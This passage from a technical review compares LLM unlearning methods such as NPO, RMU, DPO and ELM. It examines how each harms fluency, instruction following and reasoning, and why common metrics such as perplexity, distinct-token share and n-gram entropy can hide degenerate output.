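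Fan and colleagues say the logits explain why NPO harms multiple-choice scores less than writing, but they would need to take the same measurement on MMLU questions to show this.

### Utility when the model has to write

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the divergence-based methods lost much more on IFEval and GSM8K than on the multiple-choice tests, while RMU largely kept both kinds of ability. Fan and colleagues then repeated the comparison between NPO and RMU on Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from Alibaba:

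| Measure | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP accuracy (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Entailment score (lower is better) | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| MMLU | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| MathQA | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| GSM8K | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| IFEval | 0.14 | 0.45 |

The RMU model solves nine in ten of the arithmetic problems and the NPO model solves none, although most readers would call the two methods about equal from the first four rows.

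The entailment score of 0.28 makes this result stranger than the one on Llama. A model that wrote only junk would score near zero, so the NPO version of Qwen can still produce many short, correct answers, even on the topic it was supposed to forget. It fails when it has to write a whole solution, which fits the earlier calculation of how errors accumulate. The model could also be reasoning correctly but never stating its result in a form the grading software recognises, and the score alone can't rule that out.

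Among refusal-based methods, DPO looked better on written tests than on multiple choice. Its MMLU accuracy on Llama was not clearly better than that of the divergence-based methods, which is one reason researchers had seen no advantage in it. But its IFEval and GSM8K scores stayed close to the original model's. Its forgetting was weaker, with an entailment score of 0.24. Fan and colleagues write that DPO forgets best of its family when judged by written answers, but in their table IDK+AP has the best score, at 0.07.

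IDK+AP, a refusal-based method, came last of the twelve in the overall ranking, even though it contains a term meant to protect normal answers. The researchers suspect its forget loss is the cause, because it directly raises the probability of a fixed refusal, whereas DPO only trains the model to make the refusal more likely relative to the true answer. To test this, they trained with DPO for a few epochs and then switched to IDK+AP. The model kept more of its utility and still forgot, which supports their explanation. They tried this on only one pair of methods and don't offer it as a general recipe.

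Representation-based methods can also damage a model's writing. TAR, which adds tamper resistance to RMU, scored far below RMU on IFEval and GSM8K. Its entailment score was 0.00, the same as SimNPO's, compared with 0.16 for RMU. Given the lost utility, at least some of that extra "forgetting" is probably broken output.

### Were the multiple-choice scores really level?

On MMLU, the Llama model had an accuracy of 0.46 after NPO and 0.60 after RMU, which is 21 and 35 points above chance. These accuracies, mentioned earlier, come from Fan and colleagues' table on the effect of compressing the models. Their statement that NPO kept multiple-choice utility on Llama comparable to that of the representation-based methods is therefore wrong for MMLU.

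The claim may be nearer the truth for the three multiple-choice tests combined, because averaging shrinks the gap. They use a harmonic mean. Suppose, purely for illustration, that both models scored 0.50 on MathQA and on TruthfulQA. The averages would be

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.46}+\frac{1}{0.50}+\frac{1}{0.50}} \approx 0.49 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.60}+\frac{1}{0.50}+\frac{1}{0.50}} \approx 0.53$$

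The 14-point difference on MMLU has shrunk to about four points. For the averages to be equal, NPO would have to score about 0.57 on both of the other tests, seven points higher than RMU. That seems unlikely for MathQA, since NPO was two points behind RMU on Qwen.

The Qwen experiment is therefore better evidence that models with similar multiple-choice scores can differ greatly in their written answers. The gaps are four points on MMLU and two on MathQA, but 90 on GSM8K.

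Scores for one method also vary a good deal between runs. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports tests of released versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, most of them from the laboratory behind the twelve-method study. MMLU accuracy was 62.5% after RMU, 54.6% after NPO, 47.3% after IDK+AP and 24.9% after GradDiff. The NPO model wrote incoherent text whatever the input, despite its respectable MMLU score. GradDiff's score is no better than guessing, so its failure is visible from MMLU alone. The 54.6% for NPO is nearly nine points above the figure in the study, a bigger gap than the one between NPO and RMU in the post. RMU also doesn't reliably preserve MMLU accuracy, which fell by 22 points for a Llama-3-8B model in the experiments by Gandikota and colleagues described earlier.

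When one unlearning method forgets more and another retains more, neither is plainly better. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* proposes first restoring each unlearned model's performance on the material it should have kept, and then comparing how much each model has forgotten.

### What the overall ranking rewards

Fan and colleagues ranked the methods on forgetting and utility, each measured by multiple choice and by written answers, then averaged the four ranks for the final ranking. RMU had the best overall balance. DPO led the refusal-based methods, and SimNPO led the divergence-based ones.

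Ranks don't show how large the differences are. On the entailment score, NPO is one place ahead of GradDiff by 0.01, while DPO is one place ahead of ELM by 0.14. More seriously, half of the average measures forgetting, and a model that writes only junk gets the best possible entailment score. If its answer letters are also close to random, it does well on WMDP accuracy too. Four methods tie at 0.00 on entailment, and RMU comes only eighth. RMU's overall lead is more convincing because it finished first despite a scoring rule that favours broken models. SimNPO's first place within its family deserves less trust because an entailment score of 0.00 helped it. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), which compared eight methods on ten metrics, put SimNPO first outright but also warned of limitations in its ranking procedure.

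The same weakness affects the curves that Fan and colleagues drew for RMU, SimNPO and DPO by varying each method's settings. The curves plot utility against the harmonic mean of WMDP accuracy and the entailment score. With their figures for Llama, this mean is about 0.04 for NPO (from 0.28 and 0.02) and 0.20 for RMU (from 0.27 and 0.16). The two models have almost the same WMDP accuracy, so nearly all the difference comes from the entailment score, which junk output can also lower. SimNPO's curve drops quickly towards zero, but with a large loss of utility. RMU has the better trade-off as long as utility stays reasonable.

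Most of the study uses one model, one subject (biology), and automatic scores. The researchers say human readers would add evidence about the quality of the text and whether people trust it.

### Damage that passes for robustness

Fan and colleagues also attacked the unlearned models to see whether the knowledge would return. Models unlearned with GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO were more resistant to prompts designed to extract it than models unlearned with representation-based methods. The researchers suggest that this may be because these models' writing had deteriorated. A damaged model can look more resistant than a healthy one because it is less able to compose an answer that reveals the knowledge.

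The results differed when they fine-tuned the two Qwen models on unrelated data (arithmetic, movie-review sentiment and a language inference task). Performance on the forgotten biology rose to 0.53–0.70 for NPO but only 0.32–0.36 for RMU. None of this data taught biology, so NPO must have left much of the knowledge in place despite the disruption it caused. When they fine-tuned on the forget set itself, performance recovered slightly less for NPO, to 0.69 compared with 0.79 for RMU.

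Compressing a model after unlearning can also cause side effects. Developers often do this to save memory, by storing each weight in fewer bits. When Fan and colleagues reduced RMU's weights to four bits on the Harry Potter part of MUSE, its score on the material it should have kept fell from 59.6 to 25.8. Its score on questions about the forgotten books also fell, from 24.4 to 8.2, which on its own would look like better forgetting. Compression instead weakened NPO's forgetting, raising its score on the forgotten books from 2.1 to 30.3. The effect was small on WMDP, where RMU lost four points on MMLU and NPO lost none.

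### Later results

Two papers from 2026 found the same gap between method families on hazardous knowledge. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) scored the readability of what models wrote on retained material after unlearning WMDP's biology texts. RMU scored 7.15, NPO 1.71 and GradDiff 0.00. The scale looks rough, since the original model scored only 5.53 and unlearning probably didn't improve its prose, but a score of zero is still a clear sign of unreadable text.

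*RA$^2$* (2026) comes closer to measuring a side effect, because it tested writing on harmless questions derived from MMLU. Models had to write out the text of the right option in at most 32 tokens. Gradient ascent and GradDiff gave degenerate text throughout, whereas none of RMU's answers was empty, extremely short or highly repetitive. RMU still changed the model's wording. On a scale where 100 means identical wording, its answers scored 49 for overlap with the original model's, and 28 when WMDP material preceded the question. The results for RMU+LAT support the finding that more robust unlearning has worse side effects. When WMDP material preceded the question, its overlap with the correct answers was 5, compared with 18 for plain RMU.

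RMU's advantage may also be smaller on topics close to the forgotten subject, which IFEval and GSM8K don't cover. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured perplexity after RMU on Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity didn't change on Wikipedia text but rose about a hundredfold on texts that the model should have kept from the same fields as the forget set. Across twelve methods and four models, they found that the pattern of damage depended on the model and the benchmark as well as the method.

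The order of the families can reverse on other benchmarks. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) found that NPO and SimNPO had the best trade-off on TOFU, while RMU kept similar utility but forgot less consistently. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, NPO's text scored 4.05 for readability on the Harry Potter books, compared with 3.09 for RMU's. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that a small Llama model unlearned with SimNPO on TOFU still solved 64% of GSM8K problems and met all the instructions in 48% of IFEval prompts, so a divergence-based loss doesn't have to destroy a model's ability to write. The size of the task probably matters. Ataee and Triantafillou point out that removing a few recently added facts may need little change to the weights, while removing a whole field of knowledge may need a great deal.

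### Starting models that are already damaged

Fan and colleagues found that the fine-tuning TOFU and MUSE require lowers IFEval scores before any unlearning, which complicates results on both benchmarks. This is probably because thousands of examples in one style, such as TOFU's short biographical answers, teach the model to reply in that style even when a prompt asks for something else. Fan and colleagues chose WMDP partly because it doesn't require this fine-tuning.

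The choice of baseline affects how much damage a study attributes to unlearning. Suppose a chat model scores 70 on IFEval, 50 after fine-tuning on TOFU and 48 after unlearning. Measured against the released chat model, the loss is 22 points, but unlearning caused only two of them. Comparing with the retrained reference avoids this error, because that model goes through the same kind of fine-tuning without the forget set and would also score about 50.

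Even with the right baseline, part of the problem remains, because a model that has already lost much of an ability has less of it left to lose. On the Harry Potter books, the starting model in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* had a readability score of only 2.33. Every method in the comparison scored higher, including plain gradient ascent, which scored zero on the biology texts.

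## Fluency and coherence

Unlearning can damage a model's fluency (grammatical, natural sentences), coherence (sentences that fit together and relate to the question), diversity (text that doesn't keep repeating itself) or factual correctness, and any of these can fail without the others. In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) asked unlearned models for the first book by Hina Ameen, one of TOFU's invented authors. The answer in the dataset is "Manual of Mineralogy". After gradient ascent, the model repeated a garbled version of the author's name. After PERMU, their proposed method, it wrote a fluent sentence with a made-up title, "A Touch of Innocence". Text can also be fluent without being coherent. Gandikota and colleagues asked one of their test models a question about vaccines and two families of viruses, and it replied that it wasn't going to talk about abortion.

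### Where the broken text appears

Degenerate text in reply to forget-set prompts mainly harms honest users who ask about the subject, such as biology students. In privacy cases, it may also harm the person whose data the developer removed, because gibberish after someone's name suggests that there was something to remove. Degenerate text in reply to unrelated prompts harms all users without protecting anyone. Ataee and Triantafillou make the same distinction for perplexity, counting a rise on the forget set as intended and a large rise on retained texts or Wikipedia as pure damage. However, high perplexity on the forget set only means that the model no longer predicts those texts well, and it could still write well about something else.

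Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReLearn*, scored answers to forget-set and retain-set questions separately. They used Llama-2-7b-chat and KnowUnDo, a set of questions about private details that GPT-4 wrote. GPT-4o rated the fluency of each answer from 1 to 5. An answer counted as forgotten if it lacked the key names and terms or contradicted the reference, and as retained if it had them and didn't contradict it. They tested each forget loss with two retain losses, ordinary prediction loss and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model:

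| Method | Perplexity, forget questions | Fluency, forget questions | Fluency, retain questions | Share forgotten | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.60 | 4.90 | 4.99 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Gradient ascent + prediction loss | 1.33 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 43.71 | 1.20 | 3.19 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| NPO + prediction loss | 1.46 | 1.12 | 3.76 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
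| NPO + KL | 27.08 | 4.65 | 4.75 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| ReLearn | 13.23 | 4.94 | 4.99 | 0.88 | 0.74 |

With the prediction loss, NPO produced gibberish on forget questions and mostly readable text on retain questions. With KL divergence, its text was readable on both, so the forget loss alone doesn't determine whether the text becomes unreadable. But NPO with KL divergence got only about a third of the retain questions right, so readable text didn't mean that the model had kept its knowledge.

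Three volunteers also rated the fluency of answers from versions of gradient ascent and NPO that update only the weights most relevant to forgetting. The average scores were 1.02 and 1.18 out of 5. As in earlier sections, multiple-choice accuracy barely changed, with MMLU falling from 45.2% to 44.2% and 44.3%. But accuracy on GSM8K, which requires written solutions, also barely changed, falling from 19.0% to 18.6% and 18.0%. These models could apparently still write when the prompt was an arithmetic problem, so the damage was concentrated on questions that resembled the forget set. The damage was much wider in the NPO version of Qwen that solved no GSM8K problems in the twelve-method study.

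### Why gradient ascent collapses

The collapse follows from how gradient ascent changes the logits. Let y be the next token in a forget-set text, p_y its probability and z_y its logit. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_y} = 1-p_y \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_i} = -p_i \;\;\text{for } i\neq y$$

Gradient ascent lowers log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives to the target token y. If we treat the logits as independent parameters, a step of size η lowers the target's logit z_y by η(1 − p_y) and raises the logit of every other token i by ηp_i. The decrease in z_y is only 0.1η when p_y is 90%, but 0.999η when p_y has fallen to 0.1%, so it grows as the model forgets. Ordinary training has the same factor, 1 − p_y, but it moves p_y towards 1, so its updates shrink as the model learns.

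The loss also has no lower bound. Reducing an answer's probability from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ lowers the loss by 23, as much as reducing it from 1 to 10⁻¹⁰, but makes no practical difference to what the model writes. If the retain loss has equal weight, this reduction can offset a rise of almost 23 in the retain loss, so the combined objective may keep falling while the model gets worse.

In a real model, the logits aren't independent, because they all depend on the same weights. A forget-set answer contains words such as "the" and "was" as well as the secret, and gradient ascent lowers the probability of all of them. The weights that make "was" likely in that answer also help make it likely elsewhere.

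Yao and colleagues recorded an early case of lost fluency in 2023, with OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta. After about 200 batches of gradient ascent, the loss on the harmful answers had passed 60, but the model still wrote harmful replies. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches, when it replied to those prompts with only whitespace. The researchers concluded that developers should continue for three to five times as many batches after the loss has risen sharply. Without protection for normal prompts, that much training also ruined harmless replies. One model, asked which language everyone in Europe speaks, repeated the heading "### Answer:" until it reached the length limit. The researchers found that KL divergence protected normal prompts better than ordinary prediction loss, and that the normal data should have the same format as the forget set. If the formats differ, the model can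 learn to choose its reply from the format alone.

Xu and colleagues call the underlying process a "probability seesaw", because lowering one token's probability in training raises that of others. They looked at the five most probable next tokens in each model. Where Llama 2 had several plausible candidates, NPO moved the second most probable candidate into first place, and that candidate can itself be a sensitive answer. Gradient ascent also suppressed the candidates that rose, until random tokens were the most probable. Gemma had put nearly all its probability on one token, and suppressing that token immediately spread the probability over random tokens.

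They also traced how a prediction formed layer by layer for a prompt about an invented person's mailing address. In the original model, the layers first favoured general words such as "address" and "location", and then parts of the answer. In the NPO model, "address" appeared before the 20th layer, but every later layer favoured "at", and the model wrote "at" repeatedly. They based this account on a few examples.

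### How NPO slows the collapse

The weight that shrinks NPO's gradient as the model forgets follows from its loss. With r again standing for the ratio of an answer's new probability to its original one, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^\beta\right) = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\beta\, r^{\beta}}{1+r^\beta}\,\nabla_\theta \log r = \frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

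The last step works because the original model's probability is a constant. With β at 0.1, the weights are:

| Ratio r | r^0.1 | Weight on the gradient | Probability kept per token, 50-token answer | Probability kept per token, 10-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| e⁻¹⁰ (1 in 22,000) | 0.368 | 0.54 | 82% | 37% |
| e⁻⁵⁰ (1 in 5 × 10²¹) | 0.0067 | 0.013 | 37% | 0.7% |

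Once an answer's probability has fallen to e⁻⁵⁰ of its original value, NPO's weight is close to zero, whereas gradient ascent would still update the model at full strength. The last two columns point to a weakness in this weight, which depends on the probability of the whole answer. NPO stops suppressing a long answer when its tokens are only moderately less likely than before, but it reduces each token of a short answer to a small fraction of its original probability. SimNPO addresses this by dividing by answer length.

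NPO's weight is still above one half when the probability of the forget-set answer has fallen to e⁻¹⁰ of its original value, so by then the model has already taken many steps close to plain gradient ascent. The weight also depends only on that answer, so it doesn't shrink when the model's other text gets worse, and NPO can still break a model before the weight becomes small.

### How scrambled activations turn into gibberish

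RMU damages text in a different way, which is easiest to see by splitting its forget loss in two. Let z_1 to z_m be the activations at the m token positions of the forget texts, and z̄ their average. Then

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert z_j - c\,u\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar z - c\,u\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert z_j-\bar z\rVert^2$$

The first term moves the average to RMU's random target, and the second makes all the activations alike. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) uses this split to explain what information the later layers lose. Suppose the model should forget that an author's father was a florist and mother a game developer. If RMU succeeds completely, the later layers receive the same activations for both parents and must give the same answer for both. The activations are also the same from one word to the next, so the layers that choose the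 next token have no information about the current position in the sentence. The model may then repeat a token or produce one that doesn't fit.

Gandikota and colleagues also measured the size, or norm, of the activations in Zephyr-7B on forget texts. Both RMU and their own method, ELM, produced abnormal norms in the early layers. With ELM the norms returned to normal by the middle layers, but with RMU they stayed abnormal through the final layer. They suspect that the abnormal norms in the later layers damage RMU's fluency, though they didn't test this by removing them.

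Models unlearned with RMU usually don't collapse completely, which would explain why their broken answers often still consist of English words. Answers to harmless prompts can also get worse, sometimes because the prompt shares a single word with the forget set.

### What each measure can miss

**Perplexity of generated text.** Repetition can make this score misleadingly low. Suppose an unlearned model writes "at" a hundred times. The second model, which does the scoring, gives the first "at" a probability of 0.1%, but soon expects more of the same and gives each later one 95%. The perplexity is

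$$\exp\left(-\frac{\ln 0.001 + 99\ln 0.95}{100}\right) \approx 1.13$$

which is far better than the score of any normal paragraph. In the KnowUnDo results, gradient ascent with prediction loss had a perplexity of 1.33 and almost the lowest possible fluency rating, while the original model had a perplexity of 8.60.

Yao and colleagues ran into this problem in 2023 and marked the score "NM", for "not meaningful", whenever more than 80% of the output repeated a single character. All six of their unlearned models got that mark on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. More varied nonsense can also score well. One of Gandikota and colleagues' test models wrote "crefactor, 2 crefactor, 3 crefactor" and scored 9.5, while their finished method scored 11.0 (lower is better).

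Perplexity can also be misleadingly high. On TOFU, Xu and colleagues report an average perplexity above 10⁸ for NPO on retain questions, although GPT-4o rated the fluency of the same answers at 3.80. They averaged over 200 answers, so one answer with a perplexity of 2 × 10¹⁰ would produce that average.

Perplexity also depends on the model used to compute it. *CAP* (2026) treats low perplexity as a sign of coherence, but computes it with a model fine-tuned on the copyrighted text to be forgotten. That model gives the text especially low perplexity, so an unlearned model that recited it would probably get an excellent score.

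The **share of distinct tokens** detects repetition, but random text also scores high. Unrelated fragments repeat fewer tokens than normal prose, which needs words like "the". Yao and colleagues treat a high share as a sign of informative, helpful text. When they removed harmful answers from Llama 2 with gradient ascent, the share rose from 0.355 to 0.953, although they describe the outputs of their unlearned models as mostly whitespace or nonsense.

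**N-gram entropy.** An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. The entropy is −Σ f(k) log₂ f(k), where f(k) is the share of the text's n-grams that are n-gram k. It is low when a few phrases dominate. These invented answers show how it compares with the share of distinct words:

| Answer | Distinct words | Entropy of word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The author was born in Kuwait and the author wrote two novels about the sea | 80% | 3.66 |
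| Sea the two born author and was the about novels Kuwait in author the wrote | 80% | 3.81 |
| "at", fifteen times | 7% | 0 |
| Kuwait City | 100% | 0 |

The scrambled sentence beats the real one, and a correct two-word answer does no better than "at" fifteen times.

*Erasing Without Remembering* defines fluency as a weighted average of the entropies for two- and three-token runs. On TOFU, PERMU averaged 4.65 and gradient ascent 4.31. A model with unchanged weights, instructed only to act as if it knew nothing about the subject, averaged 4.28. Gradient ascent therefore looks slightly more fluent than prompting alone. It may have done little harm here because the researchers set the learning rates so that all methods kept similar utility. The gradient-ascent model still had a ROUGE score of 73 on the forgotten answers, compared with 40 for the retrained reference. The garbled book title shows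 that such text could occur, but the average doesn't show how often it did.

On ZsRE, a set of short factual questions, PERMU scored 1.00 for fluency on the forget set and gradient ascent scored 0.50, which the paper presents as nearly twice the fluency. A three-word answer has only two word pairs, so the entropy of its word pairs can't exceed 1. Scores this low probably reflect the length of the answers more than their quality.

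**Perplexity on ordinary text.** Here the unlearned model predicts text that people wrote, which can reveal damage far from the forget set. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, removed thousands of facts from two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J-6B, and then measured log perplexity on 1,000 educational web pages. They compared SeUL, which reverses the training loss on chosen words, with MEMIT and their own LaW, which edit selected weight matrices directly:

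| Model and method | After removing ZsRE facts | After removing CounterFactual facts | After removing Wikipedia facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, original | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| GPT2-XL, SeUL | 2.69 | 10.82 | 96.95 |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 2.67 | 2.70 | 2.72 |
| GPT2-XL, LaW | 2.68 | 2.73 | 2.75 |
| GPT-J-6B, original | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| GPT-J-6B, SeUL | 2.34 | 2.33 | 121.94 |
| GPT-J-6B, MEMIT | 2.31 | 2.33 | 2.37 |
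| GPT-J-6B, LaW | 2.32 | 2.35 | 2.42 |

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave each the same probability would score ln(50,257), or 10.82. The GPT2-XL model that had lost the CounterFactual facts scored no better than this. Yet it averaged 36% on three reasoning and language tests, compared with 51% for the original model and about 17% for guessing, so it must still have predicted some tokens well and others extremely badly. A score of 96.95 is much worse than uniform guessing, because it means that the model gave the right token a typical probability of about 10⁻⁴².

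The damage grew with the number of facts. GPT2-XL originally knew 1,212 ZsRE facts, 3,680 CounterFactual facts and 26,896 Wikipedia facts. After SeUL, GPT-J still answered 74% and 54% of the facts it had known in the two smaller sets, which makes its low scores there less reassuring. LaW limits how much its edit may change a layer's output on ordinary text, which helps explain its stable scores. This limit also made forgetting less complete on Wikipedia, where GPT2-XL still answered 19% of the facts.

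Stable perplexity on ordinary text doesn't guarantee good writing. The test has the model predict each token from the human-written text before it, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. Because perplexity is an average, rare errors also barely affect it. If the right token became a hundred times less likely at one position in a hundred, perplexity would rise by less than 5%, but a 200-token answer would contain about two such positions. Results on one kind of text also may not hold for another. A model whose retain set was Wikipedia may predict Wikipedia well and still write nonsense in a chat.

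**Ratings by a judge model.** A language model can score the answers. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) has a judge model choose the more grammatical of two answers, because accuracy is too coarse to capture grammar or coherence. Pairwise comparison doesn't show how good either answer is, so the judge may prefer one even when both are gibberish. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) instead has the judge decide whether each answer contains gibberish. The judge must flag gibberish even when it appears next to correct information, and must pass coherent answers even if they are wrong or are refusals. *BLADE* (2026) has the judge score accuracy and quality separately, each from 0 to 2, so that a fluent but false answer gets different scores from a garbled but correct one.

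The reply about abortion would get full marks if it were rated for fluency alone. With NPO and KL divergence, answers to retain questions averaged 4.75 for fluency but only 3.56 for relevance. Judges seem reliable, at least in the clearest cases. GPT-4o's fluency ratings for the two broken models and for ReLearn were within 0.1 of the volunteers'. Mildly awkward text would be a harder test of their agreement.

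These measures don't show whether the model forgot anything. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found no gibberish in answers to forget-set questions after ordinary fine-tuning, which barely removed the knowledge, or after IDK training, which teaches the model to answer "I don't know". The gibberish from models unlearned with gradient ascent tended to be repeated tokens, while NPO tended to produce repeated sentences.

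Forgetting scores can reward incoherent text. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* varied the strength of a term added to SimNPO. A low setting made answers more coherent than SimNPO's own, but a higher and less coherent setting got the best overall score, because degenerate text also avoids repeating the forgotten answer. The paper therefore reports both scores, and cites better resistance to relearning as evidence that the higher setting's gains didn't come only from degenerate text.

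### Training a replacement answer

Many methods don't specify what the model should write instead, so one remedy is to supply that text. Yao and colleagues tried the simplest version, training the model to answer harmful prompts with random replies taken from normal data. They hoped that training on grammatical sentences, even unrelated ones, would help the model keep its ability to form them. For OPT-1.3B, this raised the share of distinct tokens on harmful prompts from 0.118 to 0.832. For OPT-2.7B, the output was still mostly one repeated character. For Llama 2, the share fell from 0.953 to 0.240, and most of the output became one repeated character.

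ReLearn replaces each forgotten answer with a suitable new one. The large model DeepSeek-V3 first rewords every forget-set question in four ways. It then writes relevant but vague answers, and a further check sends back any that might reveal something private. For a question about how fans can contact an invented person, the new answer mentions "conventional electronic communication channels" where the old one gave an email address. ReLearn then applies ordinary fine-tuning to a mix of these answers, retain-set examples and general questions, so nothing pushes probabilities down without limit.

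The method produced text nearly as fluent as the original model's and retained far more than the other methods, but it forgot less. The scoring counted 88% of its answers as forgotten, compared with 99% for NPO with prediction loss. Part of that gap arises because the scoring counts gibberish as forgotten. Preparing the data for KnowUnDo took about 1.15 million input tokens and 310,000 output tokens, and the whole process, including training, took four hours. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be hard to scale. Vague answers can also sound informed when the model has no information to give, which fluency scores don't capture.

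ELM generates its own replacement text by continuing a forget-set prompt using the original model's probabilities, adjusted to favor what a novice would write. It then trains the new model to match those probabilities at each step. In Zephyr-7B, removing this fluency term raised reverse perplexity from 11.0 to 29.8, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 56.6% to 55.7%, so MMLU alone would hardly have shown the loss of fluency. For a Llama-3-8B model, raising the term's weight from 0 to 1 improved fluency, cutting reverse perplexity from 22.3 to 7.9, but weakened forgetting, with accuracy on the hazardous biology questions rising from 28% to 37%.

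The two largest models stayed fluent without the term. Their reverse perplexity was 5.1 for Qwen2.5-32B and 4.3 for Llama-3-70B, compared with 4.8 for both when the term was included. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that larger models identify more precisely which text shows expert knowledge.

ELM's answers had low perplexity but weren't coherent. The training text includes suggestions to change the subject to something more fun, and the model learned to do that. It answered a question about a virus protein with thoughts on computer viruses and video games, and one about reverse genetics with a page of inspirational quotations. Gandikota and colleagues list the lack of coherence among the method's limitations.

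Shkabrii and colleagues' method, PINT, trains the model so that its final-layer activations reveal as little as possible about the next token of a forget-set answer, without prescribing a replacement answer or forcing all the activations to one point. At moderate strength, the model gave the invented author's parents new occupations, actor and literature professor, much as a retrained model would. At high strength, its forget-set answers became less fluent, while its answers about retained data stayed fluent.

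Repeated unlearning may reduce fluency even when a single round does little harm. *ICU-Bench* (2026) removed information from models that handle both images and text in successive batches, and had a judge rate the fluency of short answers after each batch. For most methods, the ratings tended to fall with more batches. A developer who regularly receives deletion requests would therefore need to check the model's fluency after each round.

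## Following instructions, holding a conversation and reasoning in steps

A model can write fluent, relevant sentences and still exceed a word limit, misread a follow-up question or go wrong partway through a calculation. MMLU tests none of these abilities, yet some researchers use it as their only check for damage. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), Atil, Gupta and Passonneau removed hazardous knowledge from four models and measured the models' remaining abilities only with MMLU.

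### The tests

| Test | Sample task | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Write at least 400 words on a topic and use a given keyword three times | A program checks each requirement |
| MT-Bench | Write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with "A" | A judge model rates the replies from 1 to 10 |
| AlpacaEval | Name some famous actors who started out on Broadway | A judge model compares the reply with another model's |
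| GSM8K | Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May; how many did she sell in total? | A program looks for the final number, 72 |

In IFEval, instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual requirements the model met, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which it met all of them. Both can be scored strictly, on the reply as written, or loosely, which also accepts a reply that passes after formatting or its first or last line is removed. A nonsensical reply could satisfy a length requirement, so a good IFEval score doesn't guarantee a useful answer.

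MT-Bench consists of 80 two-part conversations, and the second request usually depends on the first reply. AlpacaEval uses single requests. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) uses them to compare an unlearned model with its own original, and computes a win rate from the unlearned model's wins W, ties T and losses L:

$$\mathrm{WR} = \frac{W + 0.5\,T}{W+T+L}$$

An undamaged model should score about 0.5.

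GSM8K problems take several steps, and one wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong. Strong models now solve nearly all of them, so researchers who work on reasoning models prefer harder tests. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems. AIME 2024 has only 30, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. BBH contains difficult logic and language tasks. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options. Reasoning models write out their working before they choose, so a model that never reaches an answer can score below the 25% expected from guessing.

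### Why unlearning might harm these abilities

One suspected cause is the retain set. Atil and colleagues used Wikitext, as many researchers have since the WMDP paper. Its encyclopedia articles contain no requests, follow-up questions or worked solutions, so the retain loss can stay low while the model gets worse at following instructions, holding a conversation and reasoning in steps.

The other possible cause is the way chat models learn to behave. Developers train a model on a huge amount of text and then teach it to follow instructions in a much shorter final stage. If that stage makes only shallow changes to the model, further training might easily undo them. Atil and colleagues cite research that compared models before and after this stage and found that the places where they stored facts hardly moved, whereas the internal directions linked to refusing requests changed a lot. This fits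 the idea that the final stage changes behaviour more than knowledge, but it doesn't show that the new behaviour is fragile.

Further training can weaken instruction following even without a forget loss, as fine-tuning on TOFU did. For reasoning models, experiments show that the content of the retain data matters a great deal. Encyclopedia text may be what harms ordinary chat models, and shallow chat training may make them vulnerable, but both explanations are still conjectures. Testing the first would require replacing only the retain set, keeping the forget loss fixed, and measuring how well the model converses.

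### A case where MMLU did give warning

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, applied RMU and LLMU to Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their version of LLMU, a method from Yao and colleagues, used only gradient ascent on the forget set and KL divergence on the retain set. They ran each method first with WMDP's biology and computer-security texts as the forget set and Wikitext as the retain set, then with a large collection of Wikipedia's biology articles as the forget set and articles on history, physics and philosophy as the retain set.

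MMLU and MT-Bench scores both fell noticeably in every case except Zephyr after RMU on WMDP. Unlearning WMDP with LLMU lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy from 65.1% to 51.2% and its MT-Bench score from 8.07 to 5.17. The model lost 35% of its MMLU score above guessing and 41% of its MT-Bench score above the lowest possible rating, so anyone who looked only at MMLU would have seen roughly how bad the damage was.

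Doshi and Stickland chose their models in a way that made such agreement likely. They tried about ten training runs for each combination and kept a checkpoint that scored below 20% on the forgotten subject, above 50% on MMLU and above 5 on MT-Bench. The last condition would have excluded a model with a good MMLU score but ruined conversational ability, so their results can't show how often that happens. Their method of scoring multiple choice may also have made MMLU more sensitive than usual. Accuracy on the forgotten subjects fell as low as 1%, far below guessing, because the models often gave no answer, which can't happen when the answer is chosen by ranking the four letters.

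They also measured perplexity on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages:

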